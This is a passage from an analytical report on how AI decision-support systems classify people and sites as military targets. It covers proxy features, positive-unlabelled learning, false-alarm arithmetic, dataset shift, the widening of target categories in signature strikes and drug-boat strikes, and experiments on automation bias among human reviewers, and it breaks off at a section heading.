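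A proxy feature, such as the night-time deliveries to the warehouse, is only correlated with the determinative one. Even a uniform is a proxy for membership of the armed forces, though in a conventional war the two coincide so closely that the difference hardly matters. Forces fighting armed groups without uniforms have to use weaker proxies. Wolf cites reports that Israel used membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequent changes of phone and frequent changes of address, none of which makes a person a lawful target. Human Rights Watch (2024) found similar signs in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200.

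Some features are too coarse for any algorithm to use well. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, imagines a model that looks for men of fighting age who are connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so a young man whose uncle worked in a ministry would meet the same criteria as a fighter, and the model could not tell them apart. Elliott concludes that killing someone based on that output alone would be reckless and criminal.

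### Combining weak proxies

Signs that reveal little individually can be informative together. Wolf imagines ten weak proxies for membership of a target class. Someone who shows one of them is only slightly more likely to be a target than someone who shows none, but someone who shows all ten has a 90% probability of being a target. With nine, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70%. A feature can also count against membership. In another of his examples, a person with nine incriminating features has a 90% probability of being a target, but that probability falls to 0.1% if the person is a woman.

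Suppose that 30,000 of 2.3 million people are fighters, so the odds that a random person is a fighter are about 1 to 76. If the traits in such a combination are independent of each other and each is three times as common among fighters as among civilians, every trait a person shows multiplies the odds by three. One trait raises the probability from 1.3% to about 4%, three raise it to 26%, and six to 91%.

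In wartime, though, many traits have a common cause. A family whose home has been destroyed may move, replace its phones and join new chat groups in the same week. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may suddenly change numbers or devices. If three of the six traits come from one such event, they carry only as much information as a single trait, and the probability is about 52% instead of 91%. Software can account for these links only if it has learned from data that contain them.

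### Learning from a few known members

Developers of a tank detector can label pictures as with or without tanks, but an intelligence service looking for members of an armed group usually has a list of people it believes to be members and a large population about whom it knows little. Learning from this second kind of data is called positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch identifies this as the method in the Unit 8200 presentation, and believes the tool shown there was either Lavender or another based on the same technology.

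A missing label does not show that someone is a civilian, although Human Rights Watch loosely describes the unlabelled data as "negative". Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that an unlabelled case may be a true negative or a positive that nobody has found yet. They compare it to medical records, where a patient with no diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes. Some methods deal with this by treating the people least like the known members as reliable negatives and training on those. Others provisionally treat everyone without a label as a negative and correct for the error afterwards.

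The correction is straightforward if the known members are a random sample of all members. The software first estimates the probability that someone with given features is on the list of known members. Dividing this by the share of all members who are on the list gives the probability that the person is a member:

P(member | features) = P(on the list | features) / c

Here c is the share of members whom the service has already identified. Suppose it has identified 3,000, and the software gives people with the plumber's features a 5% probability of being on the list. If the group has 30,000 members, c is 0.1 and the plumber's probability of membership is 50%. If the group has 15,000 members, c is 0.2 and the same data about the plumber give a probability of 25%.

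Bekker and Davis note that the data alone cannot show which figure is right, since a short list could mean either a small group or poor intelligence. The meaning of every score therefore depends on an estimate of the enemy's total strength, perhaps from a different department. The ranking does not depend on that estimate, so the software may be able to identify which of two people is more likely to be a member without being able to estimate how likely either is.

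However, known members are rarely a random sample. A service is more likely to identify people who are careless with their phones, hold senior posts or live near its informants. Software trained on them will look for similar people and may overlook members who behave differently. Bekker and Davis show that developers can correct for this bias if they understand how the labels were produced. In Wolf's example of how the bias can endanger civilians, most targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another, so the software may treat ethnicity as a proxy for being a target. It would then be more likely to flag civilians in a place where they also belong to the first group.

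In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that developers had tuned many algorithms on data that included confirmed negatives, which real users of positive-unlabeled learning do not have. An intelligence service may therefore get worse results than the published ones. No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple ones did well. Some algorithms performed much worse when the unlabelled data came from a different sampling process than the one they were designed for.

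### Seven known couriers

In June 2012, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) presented a program that searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. Their leaked slides appeared in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts had labelled data on only seven couriers, who travelled more than typical phone users. Using 80 features of travel and phone behaviour, they scanned about 55 million phone identities for others that behaved similarly. As examples of non-targets, they drew 100,000 phone identities at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This assumption does little harm when couriers are extremely rare. The same assumption about fighters would mislabel about 1,300 of the 100,000 in a population where one person in 77 was a fighter.

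To test the model, the analysts trained it on six of the seven couriers and checked whether it could find the seventh, repeating this for each courier. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The share of random phones wrongly flagged then fell to 0.008%. But a keyword search does not confirm that someone is a courier, and the filter favoured people who already fitted the expected pattern.

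Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the testing in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). He said that there are very few known terrorists to train and test such a model on, and that a test on the training records would be worthless. The slides show that the analysts did hold out the couriers, which answers part of this objection, but do not describe holding out any of the random phones. Reusing those phones would make the false alarm rate look too low. With seven couriers, finding or missing one changes the measured result by 14 percentage points. The algorithm was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and Ball told SC Magazine that it was a good one. It is unclear what the NSA used the scores for, so the slides are evidence about a method and do not show that anyone died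 because of it.

### Three measures of error

A stricter threshold flags fewer civilians but misses more real targets. Wolf illustrates this with a combination of proxy features. If the software flags only people who show all of the features, 99% of those it flags are targets, but it misses half of the real targets. If commanders decide that 90% of the features is enough, the software finds more targets but also flags more civilians.

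Three measures describe these results. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags, which is 50% for the full match. The false positive rate is the share of civilians that it flags. The share of wrong flags is the share of flagged people who are civilians. The last two measures have the same numerator, the number of flagged civilians, but very different denominators.

Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for two different measures. He defines it as the rate at which software classifies non-targets as targets, which is the false positive rate, but his numerical examples, including the 1 in 100 above, usually give the share of flags that are wrong. In a population with 30,000 fighters and 2.27 million civilians, a full match would flag 15,000 fighters. If 1 flag in 100 were wrong, it would also flag about 150 civilians. If the software instead flagged 1 civilian in 100,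 it would flag 22,700 civilians.

When real targets are rare, most of the people or objects a system flags can be non-targets, even if its false positive rate is tiny. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test finds the one who is ill and wrongly flags about ten others, so a positive result is right about 9% of the time.

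In the NSA's project, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones would produce 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if there had been 1,000, the model with the lower rate would have found 500 of them, and about 90% of the phones it flagged would have belonged to people who were not couriers.

### An invented population

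The following figures are invented and do not describe Lavender or any other real system. A territory has 2.3 million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. At a high threshold, the software flags 90% of the fighters and 0.2% of the civilians. At a lower threshold, it flags 95% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 1% |
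| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 28,500 |
| Civilians flagged | 4,540 | 22,700 |
| Total flagged | 31,540 | 51,200 |
| Share of wrong flags | 14% | 44% |

Lowering the threshold adds 1,500 fighters to the list, half of those the software had missed, but it also adds 18,160 civilians, so 92% of the additional flags are wrong. This is easy to miss from the two rates alone, because the false positive rate is still only 1%. The fighters who were easiest to recognise were already on the list, and most of the people just below the old threshold are civilians who resemble fighters.

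The size of the armed group matters as much as the threshold. If only 3,000 of the 2.3 million were fighters, the same software at the high threshold would flag 2,700 fighters and about 4,600 civilians, and 63% of its flags would be wrong. If a force tested software against a large armed group and then used it against a small one, its list could contain a much larger share of civilians without any fault in the program. A threshold that was defensible in one campaign may therefore not be defensible in another.

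### What "90% accurate" can mean

"90% accurate" could mean that 90% of the people a system flags are fighters and 10% are civilians. It could also mean that the system classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians correctly. Under the second meaning, the system would flag 27,000 fighters and 227,000 civilians in the hypothetical population, so 89% of the people flagged would be civilians.

A third possible meaning is the share of the whole population that the software classifies correctly. This measure is nearly useless when targets are rare. A program that flagged nobody would be 98.7% accurate in the invented population, because it would be right about every civilian. The high threshold is 99.7% accurate by this measure and the low one 98.9%, even though the share of wrong flags is three times as high at the low threshold.

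According to a +972 Magazine article reposted by iSideWith, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found the system 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. Longreads (2024) quotes another passage of the article, which refers to "errors" in approximately 10% of cases. Since the staff reportedly sampled people whom the system had already selected, the 10% is the share of its selections that were wrong. It does not measure the system's sensitivity or false positive rate.

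If the report is right, the size of the sample matters less than what the staff counted as correct. With 300 people, chance would rarely shift the result by more than three or four percentage points, but affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than membership of its military wing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flagged people were affiliated with the movement, but 200 of those worked only in its civil administration. The list would be 90% accurate by the reported standard, yet 300 of the people on it would be civilians. The staff's result would also apply only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample.

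### Why error rates are hard to measure in war

Calculating any of these measures requires ground truth, which means reliable knowledge of who was a fighter or what a building contained. This is often obtainable for vehicles, because engineers can photograph tanks on a test range and troops who capture an area can inspect the wrecks. For people, a force might learn the truth from prisoners, captured membership lists or an armed group's announcements of its own dead. These sources cover only some of the people flagged, often arrive late and may be wrong. A strike can also destroy evidence that the classification was mistaken.

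Forces may therefore rely on earlier suspicions. The NSA analysts noted that 21 of their 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, and took this as a sign that their approach was promising. The overlap was greater than chance would predict, but other parts of the agency may have come to suspect those people because of similar travel or contacts. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore apparently belonged to an employee of Al Jazeera. A journalist who reports on militants may well travel like a courier. The slide also gives an entry for this person in an American terrorism database, so the analysts may have counted the result as a success.

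Feedback from officers, which Colonel Yoav's unit uses to improve its algorithm, can have the same weakness. If an officer judges a proposal using the same phone records as the software, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Training on the officer's answers would then make the software better at predicting what officers approve. Experiments could test whether reviewers catch errors in practice, but even a complete and accurate record of their approvals would not establish whether the proposals were correct.

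The share of flags that are wrong is the most useful measure for protecting civilians. It is harder to obtain than sensitivity, the share of fighters the software finds, which matters most to a force hunting them. Bekker and Davis show that if the known members are a random sample of all members, developers can estimate sensitivity by holding some of them out of training and counting how many the software finds. To calculate the share of wrong flags, developers also need an estimate of how many members exist. In the invented population, the high threshold flags 31,540 people with a sensitivity of 90%. If there are 30,000 fighters, 14% of the flags are wrong. If intelligence has overestimated the group and there are only 20,000, the same list contains 18,000 fighters and 43% of the flags are wrong.

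A force can avoid relying on that estimate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of its flags, using evidence the software did not have. To measure sensitivity this way, it would also have to investigate people the software did not flag. That second sample would have to be very large, because at the high threshold only about 1 in 760 unflagged people is a fighter. Outsiders cannot carry out either investigation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, observes that nobody can fully assess the reported claims about Israel's systems unless the military grants full access to them.

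## How do target categories change over time?

A force that measures in March what share of its system's flags are wrong cannot assume the figure still holds in June. By then, headquarters may have changed the rule on whom the force can attack, officers may have lowered the threshold for flagging someone, and half the population may have fled to another city. These changes often happen together, but they cause different errors and have different remedies.

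### Rules, labels and thresholds

The most direct way to widen a target category is to change the rule. A commander issues new guidance, or a government lawyer writes an opinion, and people who were off limits become targets. Suppose a force has attacked only an armed group's 300 commanders in their homes, and a new order extends this to all 30,000 fighters. The list can now grow a hundredfold without any change to the software. The evidence for the added names is also weaker, because an intelligence service may have followed a commander for years but know an ordinary fighter only from phone records. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite reports that Israel made a similar change in October 2023.

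A change to training labels is much harder for an investigator to find later than an order, which has a date and a signature. Engineers with only a few hundred confirmed examples of an armed group's fighters may try to improve their model by adding police officers and clerks from the group's payroll under the same label, "fighter". The retrained model then gives weight to clerks' habits, such as calling a ministry during office hours, and flags more clerks as targets. The rules of engagement stay the same, and the lawyer who approved attacks on fighters may not know that the label has changed. The NSA analysts took a small step in this direction when they added phones to their training data based on a keyword search for "courier".

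The obvious reason to lower a threshold is a shortage of targets, which can arise simply because the force has worked through its list. In the invented territory with 30,000 fighters, the high threshold flags 31,540 people. A force that attacks 400 of them a day will exhaust the list in 79 days. If the commander insists on the same pace, officers have to move to the low threshold, and 92% of the people this adds are civilians. The commander, who ordered only the pace, may never have considered the resulting error rate.

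### Proxies and old records

A proxy feature can gradually replace the legal test. Suppose lawyers approve attacks on people who carry munitions for an armed group. Analysts cannot see inside lorries, so they look for night journeys on a road that leads to the front. At first they discuss what each lorry was probably carrying. After several hundred cases, they only tick a box marked "night journey" on a form. Farmers then start to drive at night because aircraft patrol the road by day. The analysts do not notice that night journeys no longer indicate munitions, because they have stopped asking about cargo. An auditor could discover this by reading the files. If the analysts justify attacking a driver without mentioning munitions, they are no longer applying the rule that the lawyers approved.

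A protected site can also stay on the target list because of an old record, as when a barracks becomes a clinic and nobody updates the record. An uncorrected record of this kind is central to the reporting on the school in Minab.

Even slow change can make many entries in a large database wrong. Suppose 95% of the entries are correct when analysts write them, and 4% of the sites change use each year. After ten years without updates, only about 63% of the entries are still correct (0.95 × 0.96¹⁰). Analysts may also make an old entry look current by copying it into a new plan with a new date. If a barracks has become a clinic and developers use the outdated database to label training images, the model will learn to classify buildings that look like the clinic as barracks.

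### Dataset shift

Software can also become less accurate even if nobody changes the rule, the labels, the threshold or the records. This happens when the data a model processes in use differ from its training data, which machine-learning researchers call dataset shift.

Let x be the data the software has on a person or object, such as the pixels of an image or a person's phone habits. Let y be 1 if the person or object belongs to the target class, and 0 if not. The software estimates P(y | x), the probability of membership given the data. A new population can differ from the old one in three standard ways.

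In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and classes does not:

P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x), while P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x)

Snow changes how a tank looks, and a model trained on summer images has seen few snow-covered tanks. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report on tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so 60% of the time, and 30% on a cloudy or snowy day. The results date from 2024 or earlier, so current versions may do much better, but the results show how far performance can fall when only the weather changes.

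In label shift, the share of real targets changes, while targets and non-targets each look the same as before:

P_new(y) ≠ P_old(y), while P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y)

Suppose a model learned from a front-line district where half of all lorries were military, and it gives one lorry an 80% probability of being military, or odds of 4 to 1. A force then uses the model in a city where one lorry in 20 is military, so the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. For an identical lorry, the odds fall to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. If the screen still displays 80%, the analyst has no reason to suspect a problem.

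Concept drift means that the same data now indicate something different:

P_new(y | x) ≠ P_old(y | x)

In the invented territory, about one person in 77 is a fighter. If 30% of fighters and 1% of civilians change phones every few months, someone who does so has a 28% probability of being a fighter. If bombing then begins, families lose their belongings, and 20% of civilians start changing phones that often, the probability falls to about 2%. A new legal rule has a similar effect because it redefines y, and software that learned the old definition will keep applying it until developers retrain it.

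Label shift also alters P(y | x), but developers can correct for it with the arithmetic above if they know the new share of targets. They can often detect covariate shift by comparing this month's images with the training set, even without knowing who or what is a real target. To detect concept drift, they need recent cases whose true status they know, and those are scarce in war. Software that scores people by their behaviour is probably the most exposed to concept drift, since war changes how nearly everyone behaves.

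### Signature strikes and military-age men

American forces changed their target categories substantially without AI. In January 2010, President Obama and his security officials studied a chart of 15 al-Qaeda suspects in Yemen, with photographs and short biographies (Becker and Shane, 2012, *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will*). Attacks on known individuals like these were called "personality strikes". In "signature strikes", American forces or the CIA attacked groups of men they could not identify because the men had characteristics associated with terrorist activity (MERIP, 2012).

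After this change, targets could be chosen by a pattern of behaviour instead of by a name and a file. Some of the patterns were loose. Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) describes documents in which the CIA listed many of the dead only as "other militants" or "foreign fighters". When an interviewer asked Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, who could be hit, he answered "a male between the ages of 20 and 40", according to Common Dreams (2013). Munter was a critic who had already left the post, and his answer is not evidence of a written rule. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan the similar term "fighting-age male" covered anyone from 15 to 70 for biometric scans.

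Signature strikes killed some people the CIA was looking for. An unnamed former military official claimed that the agency killed most of the people on its list without knowing they were there. If that is true, the patterns had some value as proxies, but it does not show how many other people matched them.

The best-known claim about how officials counted the dead in this period comes from a 2012 New York Times article. Citing several administration officials, it reported that the government's method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, says the formula is understood to date from the Bush administration. Many outlets have repeated the claim, but all rely on this article and its unnamed sources. The White House later denied that it deemed all military-aged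 males near a target to be combatants, but did not say how it decided which of them were.

### Drug boats as combatants

The American campaign against alleged drug boats is a recent example of widening a target category by declaration. Before September 2025, the US Coast Guard and law enforcement agencies treated smugglers at sea as criminals with a right to due process, according to Bertrand (2026) in *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes*. The Trump administration then told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with unnamed cartels and that the alleged smugglers were "unlawful combatants", according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report for the American Society of International Law. The smugglers were doing what they had done for decades. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes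 on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, count at least 81 destroyed vessels by 1 December 2026.

According to an article on Just Security, the notice to Congress amounts to a claim that forces may kill cartel members because of their status, as they would an enemy's soldiers. Which groups this covers is secret, though Bertrand reports a classified list of at least two dozen cartels and suspected traffickers.

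Within that class, officials also use a broad test for individuals. In The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025), Representative Sara Jacobs said Pentagon briefers told her they did not need to identify the people on a boat, only to show a connection to a listed group or an affiliate. According to a briefing quoted in the case report, the connection could be "as much as three hops away from a known member". If each person has 20 contacts and none overlap, 7,620 people are within three hops of a single member.

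The White House describes a stricter test. An official told MS NOW, in *Secret memo, public strikes*, that intelligence agencies had assessed each vessel as both affiliated with a listed group and trafficking drugs at the time. The two accounts are compatible if officials classify the boat and apply that classification to everyone aboard.

The test also differs from the reported legal theory. Two sources told The Intercept (2025) that the Justice Department's classified opinion treats the drugs as the lawful target, because selling them earns revenue for the cartels. This extends the American position on war-sustaining objects well beyond oil tankers. On this theory, a strike's legality depends on whether drugs are present. Yet Senator Tim Kaine has pointed out that congressional briefings have not named the presence of drugs among the "targeting criteria", according to Common Dreams' *Federal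 Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. If both reports are right, the force checks for proxies, such as affiliation and perhaps a known smuggling route, rather than for the drugs themselves.

The administration maintains that the strikes comply with the law of armed conflict. According to the case report, international lawyers outside the administration overwhelmingly reject this. They argue that there is no armed conflict with the cartels, so the people on the boats are civilians whom the military may not kill for smuggling. Even in an armed conflict, the crews would be lawful targets only if they were taking a direct part in hostilities or had a continuous combat function.

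Outsiders still cannot read the opinion. In September 2026 a federal judge found that the Pentagon had treated it as "its effective law and policy", as ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) reports. In late October he gave the government another 14 days to tell him confidentially who had seen it, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). The Pentagon's watchdog plans to review whether the military followed its own targeting framework but will not assess whether the strikes were legal, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026).

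Nothing in the government's stated reasoning depends on AI. The category widened through a declaration, a legal opinion and a list.

### The feedback loop

Records of past strikes can make a mistaken category look accurate. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 people flagged by its software, 140 of whom are civilians, and staff record all 1,000 as fighters. The recorded error rate is then zero instead of 14%, and commanders can cite that figure when they ask for permission to continue or expand the strikes.

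Engineers can also use the records to retrain the software. If they started with 3,000 confirmed members and add the 1,000 dead, 3.5% of the enlarged training set is mislabeled. The software selected the 140 civilians because they resembled fighters, so adding them reinforces the original error. The next model will classify people like them as fighters with more confidence. It may also get worse at finding fighters of a different kind, since its training data comes mostly from people whom earlier versions could already find. Retraining can therefore narrow a category around the wrong people as well as widen it.

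Reasonable evidence suggests that forces record the dead this way. The Intercept (2014) recounts that an unnamed official complained to The New York Times about claims that seven dead men were all militants when the people counting the bodies were "not really sure who they are". In February 2026, the US military announced, within a day of sinking their boats, that it had killed "eleven male narco-terrorists". Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that a later Pentagon report claimed the boat strikes had killed no civilians in 2025. The Pentagon's official count for that year is 153 civilian deaths, all in Yemen. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that boat strikes killed about 120 people in 2025. If they were civilians, as most outside lawyers believe, the true total is at least 273.

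Independently identifying the dead is slow. Common Dreams reports in *13 of the Nearly 200 People Murdered by Trump and Hegseth Identified* that by the time the strikes had killed at least 192 people, a team of 20 journalists had identified 13 of the men.

Officials have also used such records to defend a programme. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" in nearly a year. The counting method allowed him to make this claim, according to the New York Times reporting that ProPublica summarises.

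No public evidence shows a military retraining its targeting software on the people it has killed. That part of the loop is inferred, mostly from predictive policing. When police send patrols to districts with many recorded offences, they record more offences there, and software that learns from those records sends them back. The comparison is plausible but imperfect, because a district keeps producing new police records, while people who have been killed produce no new phone data. Armed groups also sometimes publish the names of their own dead, which could expose errors if anyone compared the lists. The closest known practice is Unit 8200's use of officers' feedback to improve its algorithm, but that feedback consists of their opinions of the algorithm's proposals. Whether the unit also uses records of the dead is unknown.

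### Narrowing a category

Commanders can narrow categories by the same means. In May 2013 the Obama administration issued rules that limited strikes outside active war zones to people who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. The rules also required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Their effect on signature strikes is less clear. The administration reportedly cut back on signature strikes that year, but the rules did not necessarily rule them out, and the government's fact sheet listed no requirement that attackers identify the people they killed.

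The boat campaign has also narrowed its targeting. US Southern Command paused the strikes in late June 2026 and resumed them in August with new guidance "to enhance positive identification" of vessels, according to an inspector general's report quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The command also said it had paused to help after an earthquake in Venezuela, and it refused to explain the new guidance. Better identification reduces mistakes within the target category but doesn't change the more disputed decision to treat smugglers as combatants.

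A no-strike list narrows a target category by excluding specific sites. A hospital on the list should not be attacked, whatever score the software gives it, or at least not until someone has explained why its protection no longer applies. The list covers only the places staff have entered, so it may omit a clinic that opened last month. Staff also need to match the no-strike list against the target list by location, because the same compound can appear as a school on one and a barracks on the other.

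When a force narrows its rule for who counts as a target, the records analysts made under the old rule stay the same. If the force decides that an armed group's cooks and accountants are no longer targets, those already on its list stay there until someone removes them, and software trained on the old list will keep proposing cooks and accountants. To apply the new rule fully, staff have to recheck existing targets against it, and engineers have to relabel the training data.

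Expiry dates would deal with old records more systematically. An entry would lose its status as a valid target on a set date unless an analyst had confirmed it with recent evidence. In the example where 4% of sites change use each year, a force that wanted at least 90% of its entries to be correct would have to recheck each one within about 16 months. The interval should depend on the target. A naval base can probably go years without a recheck, while a file on a civilian who once drove ammunition to the front may be out of date within a day. Rechecking takes a lot of work but is feasible. If each check takes two hours, about a dozen full-time analysts could recheck 10,000 records a year. The military drawback is that some real targets will lapse while they wait for a check, which matters most at the start of a war.

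### Do commanders or software cause the drift?

Some researchers blame the technology, at least in part. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems can introduce errors and bias into lethal decisions. Others put the responsibility on commanders. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch calls the technology problematic but stresses that humans decide how armies use it. The technology reporter Brian Merchant goes further in the same article: "The problem is what the AI lets militaries do." In his view, AI gives them a rationale for an agenda they already had.

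Signature strikes and the boat campaign favour the second view, because in both cases officials widened a category without needing software to suggest it. Wolf's finding that states show little sign of using AI for legal qualification also supports that view. But these cases show only that drift can happen without AI. They are also the easiest to find, since journalists can trace declarations and legal opinions. If a label were applied more loosely, or people changed how they used their phones, a category could widen without any commander knowing, and outsiders would probably never hear of it.

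Software may well also change what commanders choose to order. A rule that makes 30,000 people targets is of little use to a force that can investigate 50 a month. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven let a team of 20 do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. That kind of capacity makes a broad rule worth having. Nadibaidze and colleagues take a similar position on Gaza, attributing the destruction there to how people and machines interacted within a particular military culture and set of rules, rather than to the tools' technical characteristics.

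An invented example shows why it can be hard to divide the blame. The table gives the number of targets a force approves each month.

| | Old rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 100 | 300 |
| With software | 150 | 900 |

The wider rule alone adds 200 targets and the software alone adds 50, but together they add 800. More than two-thirds of the increase, 550 targets, appears only when the force has both. Those 550 can't be attributed to just the rule or just the software, and either the commander or the engineers could have prevented them.

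An investigator who had dated copies of the orders, threshold settings, model versions and training data could fill in a table like this for a real force. They could run last year's model on this year's data, or apply last year's rule to this year's proposals, and see which substitution removes the extra targets. If commanders are driving the change, the mix of proposed targets should shift soon after new orders, and units without the software should show a similar shift. If the software is causing the change, the mix should shift after retraining or the loss of a data source while the orders stay the same, and only in units that use the software.

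The argument about capacity needs a different kind of evidence because it is about why commanders gave the order. Minutes and messages from the weeks before a rule change could show whether commanders asked for a wider category because the enemy had changed or because the software had left them with more capacity than targets.

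## Do human reviewers catch wrong classifications?

When an AI decision-support system wrongly proposes a civilian as a target, the last safeguard is usually an officer who can reject the proposal. Experiments have produced mixed results on how well this works. West Point cadets who could check an aircraft's shape rarely abandoned a correct answer because an AI gave a different one. Volunteers who had only glimpsed a picture usually changed their answers when a robot disagreed, even though its advice was random. None of these experiments took place in a working targeting unit, where officers also have a queue of targets and superiors waiting for results.

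### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a food wholesaler that the software labelled an ammunition depot. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software gave no alert. If a new clinic is missing from the no-strike list, an officer who sees no warning may assume there is nothing to check.

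Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Researchers cannot detect either problem from how often people agree with software unless they also know which is more accurate. In the 18th Airborne Corps' tests, analysts were better than Maven at identifying tanks, so an analyst who always deferred to the software would have made more mistakes.

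Distrust of software can protect civilians or endanger them, depending on what the software concludes. In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to a brief account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

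During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people, partly because the crews relied on the system's automation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. People also made mistakes. Established practice favoured the automatic settings, so the crews trusted the machine partly because of their organisation's policy.

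### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers had randomly chosen whether each recommendation was right or wrong.

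People with a little exposure to AI were the most likely to change their answer on its advice. The estimated probability of changing an answer was 19% for those least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% and fell to 22% for the most familiar. The researchers' explanation is that beginners know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. However, these figures include changes from wrong to right. Participants had scored only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to stick to their first answer.

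Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also about 22 on average and had attended university. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or an analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in training.

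The researchers counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The table covers the rounds with an AI adviser.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
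| Predicted rate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. They are about twice as high because about half the advice was wrong. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

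The rates of about 44% and 45% are probably misleading as evidence of algorithm aversion, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and an AI advised them in about 44% of rounds. That makes about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the table. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

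More than 8.3% of wrong classifications would get past a cadet, because that figure leaves out cases where the cadet had already misidentified the aircraft and the AI then gave the same wrong answer. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, cadets finished with the right answer in roughly 69% of the rounds with wrong advice, and civilians in roughly 34%. On this estimate, people would have made most of the uncaught errors without the AI.

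Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this description made little difference to the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education helps, but they can't show this, because people who choose West Point may differ from other students before they arrive. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair, because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology.

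The results may not apply to experienced officers, or to targets that are harder to check than an aircraft. A reviewer can compare an aircraft's wing with a diagram but has no such reference for identifying a member of an armed group. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants without advice had no opportunity to revise their answers.

### Simulated decisions to kill

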